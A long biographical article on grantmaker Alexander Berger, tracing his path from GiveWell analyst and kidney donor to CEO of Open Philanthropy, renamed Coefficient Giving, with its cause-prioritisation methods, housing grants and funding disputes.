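# Alexander Berger: from GiveWell researcher to CEO of Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving

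## How did Berger get from Stanford to helping found Open Philanthropy?

Alexander Berger is an American grantmaker and the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco organisation that advises very rich donors on where to give their money. It directed more than $1 billion in 2025, according to his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Berger has spent his whole career there and at GiveWell, the charity evaluator it grew out of.

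Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007. It recommends charities that have strong evidence behind their work and a large effect per dollar. Most of the money that Berger's organisation directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna, a former journalist, and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Berger took his first job in the movement before it had that name.

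### Stanford, India and GiveWell

Berger went to Stanford to become a physicist. In *Alexander Berger On Philanthrophic Opportunities And Normal Awesome Altruism*, he told Applied Divinity that he gave up that plan after a couple of quarters of middling grades in the advanced freshman course, and began looking for principles to guide his life. He read Peter Singer, the philosopher who argues that people in rich countries have strong duties to the global poor, and was drawn to utilitarianism, roughly the view that the best act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. He thinks he became so attached to these ideas because he encountered them when he could see himself doing almost anything.

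Berger resisted Singer's arguments at first. In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*, he recalled finding them compelling but feeling beaten over the head with them. He looked for ways to avoid their conclusion, such as the thought that people living in poverty might be perfectly happy. That was hard to settle from Palo Alto, so he took time off and went to live in India.

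Every day, he walked past children begging on his way to the school where he worked. He thought that giving them money would reward them for staying out of class, so he resolved to give a couple of hundred dollars to the best charity he could find once he got home. The walk still didn't get any easier, and in 2010 he decided to pick the charity right away. He typed "best charity" into Google and found GiveWell on the first page of results. He wrote to a friend that working there would be his dream job, but that he could never get it because GiveWell had only about three employees.

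Back in the United States, he made a small donation. Hassenfeld sent a formal thank-you note to "Mr. Berger", who replied that he was a junior at Stanford and asked whether he could volunteer. He spent part of a summer adding footnotes to GiveWell's website and page numbers to its citations. He left Stanford with a BA in philosophy and an MA in education policy, and joined GiveWell's staff in July 2011. EA Forum's *Alexander Berger* lists him as the fifth employee.

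As a research analyst, he reviewed evidence and estimated cost-effectiveness for charities that GiveWell might recommend. To review the evidence, an analyst gathers the trials and surveys on a programme, such as handing out insecticide-treated bed nets, and judges how well they show that it works. To estimate cost-effectiveness, the analyst divides what the programme costs by what it achieves. The result might be in dollars per life saved, which lets a donor compare a bed-net charity with one that does something different.

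### The kidney op-ed

Berger made his first public argument, about kidneys, five months into the job. In his junior year he had read a student thesis on kidney markets for an ethics seminar. It mentioned in passing how safe donation had become, he told Stanford Magazine (*Kidneys for Sale*, 2012), with a healthy donor's risk of dying in surgery at about 1 in 3,000. He looked up data on the benefits and found that a transplant gives the recipient about ten more years of life, on average, than dialysis does.

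He reasoned from these figures in terms of expected value, weighting each outcome by its probability. Taking a 1 in 3,000 chance of death to save one person seemed to him equivalent to sacrificing himself to save 3,000, and he wanted to be someone who would do that. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit, since each recipient gains ten years rather than a whole life. Even so, on his numbers, 3,000 donations would give the recipients some 30,000 years in total and kill one donor. A writer at Econlib, an economics site, accepted the same risk figure but called it "huge" and reason enough never to donate to a stranger. They disagreed about how much danger a person should accept for a stranger, which more data would not have resolved.

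Berger arranged to give a kidney anyway, but he told Rob Reich, a Stanford professor, that he wished patients did not have to rely on the charity of strangers. Reich suggested that he try to change the policy and helped him reach the right people at The New York Times, which ran his op-ed three days before the operation. In *Why Selling Kidneys Should Be Legal*, Berger (2011) pointed out that more than 34,000 Americans had joined the waiting list in 2010 while fewer than 17,000 had received a kidney, and that a 1984 law forbade paying donors. He wanted a legal market with one buyer, either the government or a nonprofit that it chose. The buyer would pay around $50,000 per kidney and allocate the organs by need, and the patient's insurer or Medicare would cover the cost. Because a transplant saves more than $100,000 compared with dialysis, the government could save money even after the payment.

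The Dish's *In Defense Of Kidney Markets* (2011) included a reply from Samir Chopra, who predicted that so many desperate people would offer to sell a kidney that the price would collapse. That is a good objection to an open market but a weaker one to Berger's scheme, in which sellers do not bid against each other, though a single buyer could still set a low price. Chopra's other objection, that the market would depend on an economy that makes people poor enough to want to sell, applies at any price.

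Ten years later, Berger told 80,000 Hours why he thought the idea had made no progress. He said opponents fear coercion, and many of them, with the Catholic Church a major force, believe the integrity of the body should never be violated. He answered the coercion concern by arguing that a system that exploits donors should treat them better. He offered paid surrogacy as a model, since people generally see surrogates as both wanting the money and doing a good thing. He was candid that he simply did not share the intuition about bodily integrity, but that gives people who do share it no reason to change their minds.

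### From GiveWell Labs to Open Philanthropy

By then, GiveWell was looking beyond proven charities. In *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, published that September, Karnofsky (2011) described two limits on its research. Analysts looked only in areas that GiveWell had declared in advance, and they had to recommend charities without knowing how much money would follow, which ruled out any group that could not use a small or a large sum equally well. GiveWell Labs would drop both limits. Karnofsky gave it about a quarter of GiveWell's research time and at least $1 million that donors had promised before seeing any projects. Tuna and Moskovitz soon became its partners through Good Ventures, a much larger prospective backer.

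The project took the name Open Philanthropy in August 2014. Karnofsky (2014) explained in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* that "open" meant both open-minded about causes and open about the work. He added that the project was still only a brand, and that everyone working on it was formally on the staff of GiveWell or Good Ventures.

Open Philanthropy became legally independent of GiveWell on 1 June 2017. Karnofsky (2017) wrote in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that by 2016 most staff were working on one project or the other, and the shared name was causing trouble. Would-be grantees assumed that Open Philanthropy wanted GiveWell's level of proof, while its more debatable grants put GiveWell's reputation for caution at risk. Open Philanthropy became a limited liability company, which gave up the tax deduction on its running expenses but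 left staff free to recommend investments and gifts to groups that lobby. The company employed the staff, and Good Ventures or another fund made the grants, which is why the company described itself as "recommending" them in its write-ups. It continued to support GiveWell's recommendations after the separation. In November 2026 Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures brought their commitments to those recommendations to $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028, as Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*.

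Whether Berger counts as a founder depends partly on when one dates the founding. Coefficient Giving's official biography, *Alexander Berger*, says he co-founded the project in 2011 and became the independent organisation's first employee in 2017. Karnofsky called him a co-founder in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* (2021), which announced Berger's promotion, and again in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* (2023), where he specified that he meant the GiveWell Labs period. In the same 2023 post, Berger recalled when "Holden, Cari, Dustin and I" were starting to think about the mission together.

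Some reference entries leave him out and list Karnofsky, Moskovitz and Tuna. That list matches who had the authority and the money in 2011. Karnofsky ran GiveWell with Hassenfeld, and his announcement of GiveWell Labs does not mention Berger, who was 21 and two months into his first job. The evidence for including Berger is what people inside the organisation said later. Karnofsky's account is somewhat credible because he had nothing obvious to gain by sharing the credit, though he did so in posts celebrating a colleague's promotion. Berger is probably best described as an early staff member on a project that others had the power to start, and as a full founder of the company that emerged in 2017. He sat on its first five-member board with Karnofsky, Hassenfeld, Tuna and Moskovitz.

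### Choosing causes, and a bet on housing

At Open Philanthropy, Berger led the first process for choosing focus areas, then the hiring and training of program officers, the specialists who find and oversee grants in a given field. The project judged causes on importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how badly), neglectedness (how little attention it gets from others, especially big donors) and tractability (whether a funder could help solve it). Berger also became the program officer for US policy, a portfolio that came to include criminal justice, macroeconomic policy and housing.

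Housing did well on the first two tests. Berger later wrote in Stanford Social Innovation Review that by the early 2010s academics broadly agreed that zoning rules held back construction and pushed up rents, but that politicians left the rules alone because voters were not asking for change. Hardly anyone was organising the people who would gain from more building. In 2015 Open Philanthropy began funding the few who were trying, who called themselves YIMBYs, for "yes in my back yard".

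One early grant went to the California Renters Legal Advocacy and Education Fund, or CaRLA, which Sonja Trauss, a San Francisco activist, had just co-founded. Trauss told Berger about the plan. In June 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $300,000 over two years. At the time, CaRLA had $100,000 from one other donor. The group meant to sue towns that rejected housing that state law entitled developers to build. It planned to start with Lafayette, east of San Francisco, which had turned down a plan for 315 apartments in favour of a less dense one. Open Philanthropy rated the grant "riskier than usual" in its write-up, noting that Trauss was controversial and had little experience running a formal organisation, that the lawsuits might fail, and that even a victory might not change how other towns behaved.

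By March 2017 CaRLA had a second suit, this one against Berkeley. Trauss discussed it with Open Philanthropy's staff in Coefficient Giving's *Sonja Trauss, Co-founder, California Renters Legal Advocacy and Education Fund (CaRLA)* (2017). Berger also handled a renewal of the 2016 grant, which came to $340,000 after CaRLA returned $60,000 unspent in November 2019.

Open Philanthropy put larger sums into changing the law. Advocates who had already received its funding sponsored a successful bill in 2017 to strengthen the Housing Accountability Act, the law behind the Lafayette suit, and then set up California YIMBY to lobby across the state. One of them, Brian Hanlon, was a US Forest Service employee who had campaigned as a volunteer until a grant let him do it full-time. Berger was the investigator for the new group's grants, and Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 in April 2018, another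 $350,000 that August to complete a match, and $2 million over two years in April 2019.

Open Philanthropy's 2019 write-up, *California YIMBY*, calculates that a campaign in a city such as Palo Alto would have to be 500 to 1,000 times easier than a statewide campaign to be worth as much, because such cities were permitting 100 to 200 homes a year, compared with about 100,000 in the whole state. It estimates that each new home in coastal California was worth in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars to society. About a third of that came from lower rents, which move money from landlords to poorer tenants, and the rest from higher earnings for people who could move to or stay in places with better-paid work.

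Suppose that a home is worth $200,000 and that the grant raised the chance of a million extra homes by 0.1 percentage points. The expected gain is 1,000 homes, or $200 million, which is a hundred times the grant. The value per home depends on strong assumptions, including that workers who move earn more because of the place. The change in probability is even less certain because nobody can observe it, and the expected gain is proportional to it.

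In October 2025 California's governor signed SB 79, which legalises apartment buildings near frequent public transport. Berger has called it perhaps the largest YIMBY victory of all time and credits California YIMBY with helping to secure it. He wrote in the magazine article that the law could lead to hundreds of thousands more homes, and more confidently in the letter to Coefficient Giving's supporters that it will enable them.

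There is a decent case that the grants made a real contribution. The money came early, other large funders were scarce, and Berger recalls that a few small grants were enough to make Open Philanthropy the biggest funder of the young movement. Hanlon's move to full-time work plausibly led to a statewide lobby sooner. The grants' contribution to SB 79 is much harder to establish. The law came seven years after the first California YIMBY grant, and in that time other donors, local activists and legislators also contributed, while high rents strengthened the case for reform. Open Philanthropy also chose this example from a housing programme that *Land Use Reform* put at 44 grants and more than $20 million, and no outside evaluation supports the claim. Berger's own role had shrunk well before the law passed. When Open Philanthropy gave California YIMBY a further $2.6 million in 2021, the year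 he became co-CEO, Otis Reid was the investigator.

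## How did he lead the global health and wellbeing work and become co-CEO?

When Berger was promoted to co-CEO in 2021, he already oversaw the grants for science, policy and farm animals, while Karnofsky had turned to causes that might affect the very long-run future. Karnofsky wrote that the promotion would recognise this existing division of work. From then on, each of them reported directly to the board.

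Berger took charge of global health and development, including the grants to GiveWell's recommended charities, along with scientific research, farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform. He also kept charge of the researchers who looked for new causes. Karnofsky kept responsibility for biosecurity, the risks from advanced AI, and the effort to draw more people into such work. Longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a leading moral priority, guided Karnofsky's half of the organisation.

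Staff had called Berger's half of the work "short-termism" and then "near-termism", to contrast it with the other half. Karnofsky thought this gave the false impression that the work placed no value on future generations. After surveying people inside and outside the organisation, they chose "global health and wellbeing", which described what the grants were for.

Karnofsky also explained that, in practice, Berger's team gave more weight to evidence and track record than his own longtermist team did, though it still backed long shots in science and policy. Berger's team expected recognisable results within about ten years, whereas some of the premises behind longtermist grants might stay unclear for decades. It measured success in health and wellbeing, for example in years of life gained, while Karnofsky's team looked at how much a grant raised the chance of a very long-lasting, good future.

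In July 2021 Berger was overseeing about $175 million in grants a year, according to 80,000 Hours. Program officers chose most of the grants. Berger spent much of his time finding new causes, because he had come to doubt that some of the existing ones were good enough.

### Bed nets as the benchmark

He had explained the problem in July 2019, in Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*. In its early years, Open Philanthropy compared grants meant to help people today with cash gifts to the very poor, like those the charity GiveDirectly makes. It assumed that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so that doubling a person's income adds the same amount of wellbeing at any starting income. Under this assumption, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone with a hundredth of the income.

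GiveDirectly's recipients lived on about $290 a year, while the average American lived on more than $34,000. That amount could double one American's income for a year or, after overheads of about 10%, double the incomes of about 106 recipients. Open Philanthropy rounded the ratio to 100. A grant to raise American incomes therefore had to produce at least $100 for every dollar spent to do as much good as giving cash to the poor.

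By the end of 2018 this bar looked too low. GiveWell had found seven charities that it rated at roughly 5 to 15 times as cost-effective as cash, and they could use another $290 million. Multiplying those ratings by the original 100 gave a bar of 500 to 1,500, which Berger rounded to 1,000. A $1 million campaign for better economic policy in the United States now had to be worth $1 billion to Americans to match a bed-net charity.

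Berger looked at 33 of Open Philanthropy's larger grants, worth $73 million in all, for which staff had estimated the value in advance. All 33 passed the old bar, but only eight, worth about $32 million, reached 1,000. More than half of that money was a single grant to Target Malaria, a consortium that hopes to use genetic engineering to sharply reduce the population of a mosquito species that spreads malaria in Africa.

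He also thought the estimates were too generous. Staff made them for grants they already wanted to recommend, and often ignored diminishing returns or the chance that the research behind a policy would fail to replicate. Weighted by dollars, the 33 grants averaged slightly more than 1,000, but this is a weak defence of them because it only just passes, on numbers Berger himself considered inflated. One or two big successes could still justify the whole portfolio, and people who think they owe more to their fellow citizens would rate the American grants higher. Berger announced no rapid changes in 2019. In 2021 he told 80,000 Hours that he did not plan to expand the US policy work much, and the criminal justice programme left that year to become a separate organisation, Just Impact.

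The multiple for bed nets is imprecise. In July 2021, Berger put it at about ten times cash, which gives the bar of 1,000. That December, he told Applied Divinity that GiveWell's top charities were "more than five times" better than cash, which implies only that the bar is above 500. The two statements are compatible, but a US policy grant scoring 700 would miss the first bar and might clear the second.

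### Weighing health against income

Comparing bed nets with cash also requires judging how much income a year of healthy life is worth. Open Philanthropy had valued a year of healthy life at $50,000, the same as raising 100 people's incomes by 1% for a year, so a charity that saved one for $50 scored 1,000.

In November 2021, Berger and Peter Favaloro, a research fellow on his team, doubled the figure to $100,000 in *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause prioritization framework* (Favaloro and Berger, 2021). Part of their evidence came from a survey of families in rural Kenya and Ghana, who valued an extra year of life at about 2.1 to 3.8 years of income. Studies of life satisfaction also pointed to a higher figure. Berger recalled that he had once resisted going much above national income per head, because a higher figure implied that more value was at stake than all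 the resources in the economy. He now thought this had been a mistake.

The new weight raised the score of GiveWell's typical mix of charities by only about 25%, because roughly half of their benefit came through income and Favaloro and Berger also began counting fewer lost years for each child's death. That change alone would have raised the bar to about 1,300. But Open Philanthropy and other donors had more to give than they had expected in 2019. Favaloro and Berger estimated that doubling the money for GiveWell's charities would reduce the good done by the last dollar by about 23%, because donors fund the best opportunities first. This brought the bar back to roughly 1,000, with GiveWell's last dollar doing seven to eight times as much good as cash.

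The lower real bar meant more money for those charities. According to Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy recommended $300 million for them in 2021, up from $100 million the year before, so the $175 million a year quoted that July was soon out of date. Devex's *3 ways evidence-minded donors can prioritize their giving* reported that the whole organisation planned to give another $1 billion in 2022 and 2023. Open Philanthropy committed $350 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2022, but Berger and Oehlsen then promised $300 million over three years in *Our planned allocation to GiveWell’s recommendations*, returning the annual figure to its 2020 level.

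Berger told Applied Divinity that there were plenty of reasonable objections to any particular measure of health, but that a donor who wants to help people more rather than less has to compare options, and numbers make that possible. He and Favaloro said they were not confident that the bar, or the estimates they compared with it, were within a factor of two of correct. Open Philanthropy could use such a rough bar to reject a grant that scores 100, but not to choose between one that scores 800 and one that scores 1,000, as it acknowledged in the framework.

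Plant (2022), in *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy's Cause Prioritisation Framework*, raised a deeper objection, that in practice the method weighs only higher incomes and longer lives. This matters for mental illness, which can ruin a life without shortening it. Berger had kept mental health on his long list of possible causes, but doubted it would beat bed nets unless one believed that some suffering is worse than death.

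On paternalism, he told Applied Divinity that donors who worry most about it should consider GiveDirectly, which lets poor people decide for themselves. He preferred bed nets because most of the people they save are children under five, who can't buy their own, and because the insecticide kills mosquitoes that would otherwise bite the neighbours, so a family buying only for itself would buy too few. This answers the objection well for bed nets, but not for everything his team funded. The survey in Kenya and Ghana, in which people like the beneficiaries said how they would make the trade-off, answers it more generally. But the weight that Favaloro and Berger chose, equal to two years of income, was just below the range those families gave.

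### The search for better causes

In 2019, Berger concluded that if research and advocacy could multiply the value of a dollar spent on Americans, they should do the same for a dollar spent on the world's poorest people. He hired researchers to look for causes where research and advocacy could help the very poor. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) describes the work as choosing focus areas by their expected net benefits.

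By July 2021 Berger thought Open Philanthropy could match GiveWell's charities but not do much better, because it expected to give away $1 billion a year eventually. The world loses about 2.5 billion years of healthy life annually to death and illness, and GiveWell's charities could save one for about $50. At that rate, $1 billion a year would save 20 million years, or 0.8% of the total. Anything ten times better would have to remove 8% of the world's disease burden for the same money, and anything a hundred times better would have to remove 80%. A small donor might still find opportunities that good.

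South Asian air quality was its first new cause in a long time. Berger told 80,000 Hours that air pollution in India accounted for almost 3% of healthy years lost worldwide, yet philanthropists spent only about $7 million a year on it. He estimated that if Open Philanthropy quadrupled that funding, cutting the pollution by only about 1% would be enough to beat GiveWell's charities. His estimate holds by a narrow margin. An extra $21 million that saved 1% of those years, about 750,000, would cost $28 per year saved, compared with GiveWell's $50. Berger acknowledged that the research might overstate the harm by a factor of two, which would raise the cost to $56.

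He acknowledged that progress would be difficult. Foreign foundations face growing obstacles in India. The smoke comes from stoves, crop fires, vehicles and power stations, so no single law would clear it. The first grant paid for a network of cheap sensors.

The other new programme, global aid policy, would fund advocates who press rich countries to give more aid and spend it better. Berger was interested in newer donors such as South Korea and Japan as well as in the United States and Europe. By November Open Philanthropy had hired someone to lead each programme. In 2022 it invited the public to propose further causes and received more than 150 entries. By May 2024 its programmes also included global health research and development, global public health policy, and effective giving and careers, according to its *Exploring Cause Prioritization in the Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2024).

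Berger also tried giving money to other foundations and letting them choose the grants. In February 2022, Berger, Oehlsen and Smith offered $150 million to between one and five outstanding programmes elsewhere (*Open Philanthropy's Regranting Challenge*, 2022). They wanted to see whether adding to the budgets of good grantmakers would work better than trying to copy them. Smith, Oehlsen and Berger (2023) wrote in *Announcing the Awardees for Our $150M Regranting Challenge* that some of these organisations did better work in their fields than Open Philanthropy could.

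The Gates Foundation's Global Health Innovation programme received $65 million and its education programme $5 million. Smith and colleagues awarded $45 million to Development Innovation Ventures, a US government fund, $25 million to the Eleanor Crook Foundation and $10 million to the Tara Climate Foundation. Nearly half the money went to one of the richest foundations in the world, which was odd for an organisation that prizes neglected causes. But Favaloro and Berger had already written that the last dollar Gates spent on health research might plausibly do more good than GiveWell's last dollar, though they had little data.

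### The argument with longtermism

Berger made his fullest case for this work over longtermism in the July 2021 interview. He said donors could save a great many lives and see whether their methods were working as they went. Money for campaigns to get hens out of cages had grown more than tenfold because funders saw the early campaigns succeed. If the US prison population had kept rising through five years of criminal justice grants, Open Philanthropy would have had reason to question those grants. Longtermists could check whether a project met its immediate goals, but nobody could observe whether the risk of human extinction had fallen.

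He also thought longtermists were short of good things to fund. Karnofsky's team was spending well under its budget because it didn't know where to put the money. Berger found that longtermist proposals tended either to become bland or to be hard to defend as reliably good. He was especially doubtful about vague aims such as improving society's judgement. He suggested that better forecasting might not even prevent wars, since China might be more likely to invade Taiwan if it could predict the American response.

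Efforts to reduce a risk could also make it worse. Berger cited the physicist Michael Nielsen's view that effective altruists' worries about AI had helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies racing to build it. Berger said the movement had not grappled with this possibility, though he didn't say that Nielsen was right.

Rob Wiblin, who was interviewing Berger, gave a reply on behalf of longtermists. He argued that even if there is a 50% chance that the far future is too chaotic to influence, trying to improve it is worthwhile overall, because nothing is lost if it is too chaotic, and otherwise people who try will probably do more good than harm. Berger accepted most of this but not the assumption that good intentions usually help. He thought that assumption was reasonable in everyday life but a very bad guide to man-made catastrophes, where even drawing attention to a danger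 might give someone the idea of causing it. Wiblin also pointed out that engineers working on the safety of existing AI systems get quick feedback, and Berger agreed that such work was "awesome".

Berger admitted that the uncertainty also weakens the case for his own side. Someone who saved a neighbour's life 10,000 years ago may have had most of their effect by slightly speeding up the rest of history, which they could never have foreseen. A bed net's distant effects are just as hard to predict. Its immediate benefit is large, but whether that is enough depends on how much one trusts long chains of reasoning about everything else. Berger trusted such reasoning less than most longtermists did, and he saw this as the real disagreement, more than any difference in values.

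His answer was worldview diversification, which means dividing a budget among several moral and empirical outlooks. He used caged hens as an example. If a day of a hen's suffering counts for about as much as a day of a person's, there are so many caged hens that they should get the whole budget, and if it counts for nothing, they should get none. Weighting each view by its probability still tends to give one cause everything, so Open Philanthropy set aside separate shares for people alive today, animals and the long-run future. Berger expected about half the money to go to longtermism, though he thought anything from 30% to 70% was possible. He conceded that he had no rigorous principle for setting the shares or for deciding how many worldviews deserved one, which leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever divides the money. He still preferred this to letting the whole budget depend on a guess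 about how much a hen's suffering counts.

Berger's ethics were never far from the longtermists'. He told Applied Divinity that he had come to accept total utilitarianism, which holds that creating a happy life does good in much the way that saving one does, so a future with vast numbers of people matters enormously. He told 80,000 Hours that the world had too few longtermists and that he did not want to talk anyone out of being one. When Applied Divinity asked what he would change if he were suddenly in charge of Karnofsky's side, as he would be within two years, he said that things "would not be that different". He said he would keep funding AI safety, biosecurity and the growth of the longtermist community, with a slight preference for projects that also made sense to non-longtermists.

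## What has he changed as sole CEO?

Berger became sole CEO in July 2023, after running the whole organisation while Karnofsky was on leave to work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy (2023) told its newsletter readers in May that the leave would last three months. Karnofsky had considered joining or founding another organisation, but stayed as Director of AI Strategy. Berger gave his old job, running global health and wellbeing, to Emily Oehlsen, who had joined two years earlier on the team that looked for new causes.

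Karnofsky left altogether on 29 April 2024 to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, Berger (2024) wrote that Karnofsky had done far more than anyone else to shape the organisation's culture and views.

By then Berger had a new leadership team, which Open Philanthropy had introduced that winter. Howie Lempel, an early employee, was interim head of global catastrophic risks, the new name for the longtermist half. A year later, only Berger and Oehlsen were still on the team. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) announced that Oehlsen was now president and his second-in-command, with AI and biosecurity among her responsibilities. Otis Reid took over global health and wellbeing. Naina Bajekal, an editor from TIME, ran communications, and Liz Givens, a fundraiser, ran partnerships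 with donors. Berger admitted that the turnover, with several interim leaders at once, had been a lot for staff to manage while the organisation grew from just over 100 people to nearly 150.

### Good Ventures pulls back

After Berger's promotion, Open Philanthropy could still only recommend how Tuna and Moskovitz spent their fortune. "We're not a foundation", Berger (2024) reminded readers in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*. He also wrote that the couple had become more involved and would now have a say in some decisions that staff had recently made alone.

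Three months later the couple turned down some of Open Philanthropy's recommendations. Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grants and less than 10% of any one focus area, and that by default it would not enter new causes in the near term. It said it had expanded too fast and wanted to concentrate on work its leaders believed in and had time for. It also said that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision.

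Good Ventures did not list the areas it would stop funding, but readers of the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, worked out that they included wild animals, shrimp and insects, and "digital minds", meaning research on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. In *Has your organisation lost funding*, a contributor from the research group Rethink Priorities wrote that Good Ventures had supported much of the group's work on invertebrates and wild animals. Another donor, the Navigation Fund, agreed to fund the insect work through 2026, but other projects had no secure funding.

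In *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger (2024) apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise and for Open Philanthropy's failure to anticipate it better. He called heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially for work on catastrophic risks. He also said his staff had wanted to explore digital minds, and invited other donors to get in touch.

The sharpest critic in the comments was Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong. He thought Good Ventures was blacklisting certain methods and conclusions more than it was narrowing its priorities. He believed the movement's willingness to explore strange questions had attracted other wealthy donors, so dropping those questions would leave it with less money as well as fewer ideas. He also complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged his attempts to bring in more funders.

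Moskovitz replied that he could not know every grantee but felt responsible for what they did with his money, and that defending grants he did not believe in took energy and attention. He had deferred to the staff for a long time, "until it became too much", and no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to continue. Unlike Habryka, he thought the movement had become less attractive to other funders as it grew stranger. Outside money has since grown quickly, but this is weak evidence for his view because most of it went to global health, where the dispute hardly applies.

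One reader suspected that Open Philanthropy's leaders had told staff to stop working on the abandoned areas. Berger answered that they were open to funding those areas if a new donor wanted to. Habryka doubted this could work, because the staff would still be protecting Moskovitz's reputation when they advised somebody else. Moskovitz said that his power came from the lack of other donors rather than from formal control, and that he would be happy to leave the board.

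The episode suggests that Berger had wide discretion as long as his funders were content, and they kept increasing their giving overall. But he had to apologise for a decision he had not made, and his staff's interest in digital minds was not enough to get grants for it. In October 2025 an update to *An update from Good Ventures* reported that the couple were again open to that work, and to some other areas case by case.

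### Lead and the first pooled fund

Open Philanthropy had always meant to advise other donors once it could spend Good Ventures' money at the rate the couple wanted. Berger was already planning a fund with several donors in March 2024, and the withdrawals made him move faster. The movement had also lost its other very large donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in late 2022. Berger admitted that Open Philanthropy had expected FTX's fund to give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks.

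The Lead Exposure Action Fund opened in 2024. In an essay that Coefficient Giving (2025) published, Berger used it to show how the organisation chooses a cause:

| Test | Findings on lead |
|---|---|
| Importance | About 1 million deaths a year, similar to tuberculosis or malaria, as well as damage to children's brains |
| Neglectedness | $10–15 million a year from philanthropists, less than 1% of the funding for tuberculosis or malaria |
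| Tractability | Blood lead levels fell by roughly 30% in Bangladesh after the authorities acted on contaminated turmeric |

The Bangladesh result is encouraging, though it compares levels before and after in a single country. Lead also suits a fund with many donors because they can check progress. Blood tests show whether exposure is falling, and in the meantime staff can measure the lead in spices and paint.

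The idea of pooling money came from a donor who had been looking into environmental toxins and had independently settled on lead. Twelve partners, including the Gates Foundation and Good Ventures, eventually committed more than $125 million. In March 2025, the total was $104 million over four years, or $26 million a year, about twice what all philanthropists had been giving. Some of that may have replaced earlier grants, since Open Philanthropy and GiveWell were already among the largest funders of lead work in poorer countries.

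Berger thinks he should have started much sooner. Open Philanthropy considered lead in 2019 and commissioned a report that appeared in 2021, but decided that GiveWell had the problem covered. In March 2023 it was about to look for someone to run a programme, but waited for a review of its budgets. Each delay seemed reasonable to him at the time, but together they set the work back by years. Tuna said in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that this was the area where she wished they had moved faster.

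A second pooled fund, the Abundance and Growth Fund, followed in 2025 with $120 million to speed up economic growth and scientific progress. Matt Clancy, who had led the work on innovation policy, built its team. Berger also started a programme on growth in poorer countries, a subject he had long thought important but lacking in good grant opportunities. The Livelihood Impact Fund, one of the lead donors, agreed to add to the programme's budget.

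Donors can also ask for a list of individual grants to choose from, or for help choosing a cause or handling the paperwork. The advice is free. In March 2025 Berger was looking mainly for people who gave at least $1 million a year, and by November he had lowered the figure to $250,000.

Donors other than Good Ventures provided more than $100 million in 2024, about 15% of the total, and more than $200 million in 2025, roughly a fifth of what the organisation directed that year. Good Ventures remained by far the largest source.

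Outside money also complicates worldview diversification, because a donor who cares about lead may have no interest in hens. If such a donor gives $10 million for lead and Berger's staff respond by moving $10 million of Good Ventures' money from lead to hens, the donor has in effect paid for hens. Berger acknowledged that he had no clear principles for handling this beyond telling donors about the risk and the safeguards in each case. He also said it was increasingly wrong to think of the organisation as a single funder making decisions from the top.

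### A new name

The old name now caused problems. Many outsiders thought Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were the same thing, which made it awkward to ask other donors for money. According to *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, the EA Forum version of the announcement, journalists had mistaken it for part of OpenAI, and potential grantees had mistaken it for George Soros's Open Society Foundations.

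Open Philanthropy had also become less open. In its early years it published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and even wrote about the possible drawbacks of new hires. In Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), Bajekal explained that this approach "didn't scale well" and that openness was now one value among several.

The leadership team met in February 2025 to decide whether to refresh only the website or also change the name. They agreed to look for a new name but keep the old one unless they found something they liked better. A naming agency proposed Coefficient Giving. In mathematics, a coefficient multiplies whatever is next to it, and the organisation hopes to multiply the effect of a gift. The "co" also stands for collaboration and "efficient" for cost-effectiveness. Tuna credits Berger with the final decision, which he announced on 18 November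 2025.

Forum readers were lukewarm about the name, which several found clunky or too mathematical. Agnes Stenlund, whose comment appears in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, was wary of any name that needs so much explaining, since most people will never hear the explanation. Others replied that a name only has to be distinctive, and that very rich donors are a small audience who will soon learn what the organisation does.

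The main practical change was that programmes became funds, which any donor can support without paying for the rest of the organisation's work. Each fund now has its own page with a selection of its grants, replacing the old central database. That database had left out most outside donors' money, but it had given the public a convenient way to add up what Good Ventures was paying for. In the discussion under *Eric Dalva’s quick takes*, one reader asked whether the organisation still publishes an overview of its giving, and another could only suggest a separate database of effective altruism grants.

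### The effective altruism label

The staff member who posted the news on the forum expected readers to ask whether Coefficient Giving's relationship with effective altruism had changed, and answered "Nope". It would continue to fund groups that help the movement grow. Most replies were about the name rather than the movement.

That answer is accurate about the grants, but Berger had wanted some distance from the effective altruism brand since at least March 2024. He wrote then that many of his programmes had little or no connection to effective altruism, and that he hoped for more independence from a community and brand that the organisation couldn't control and didn't want to.

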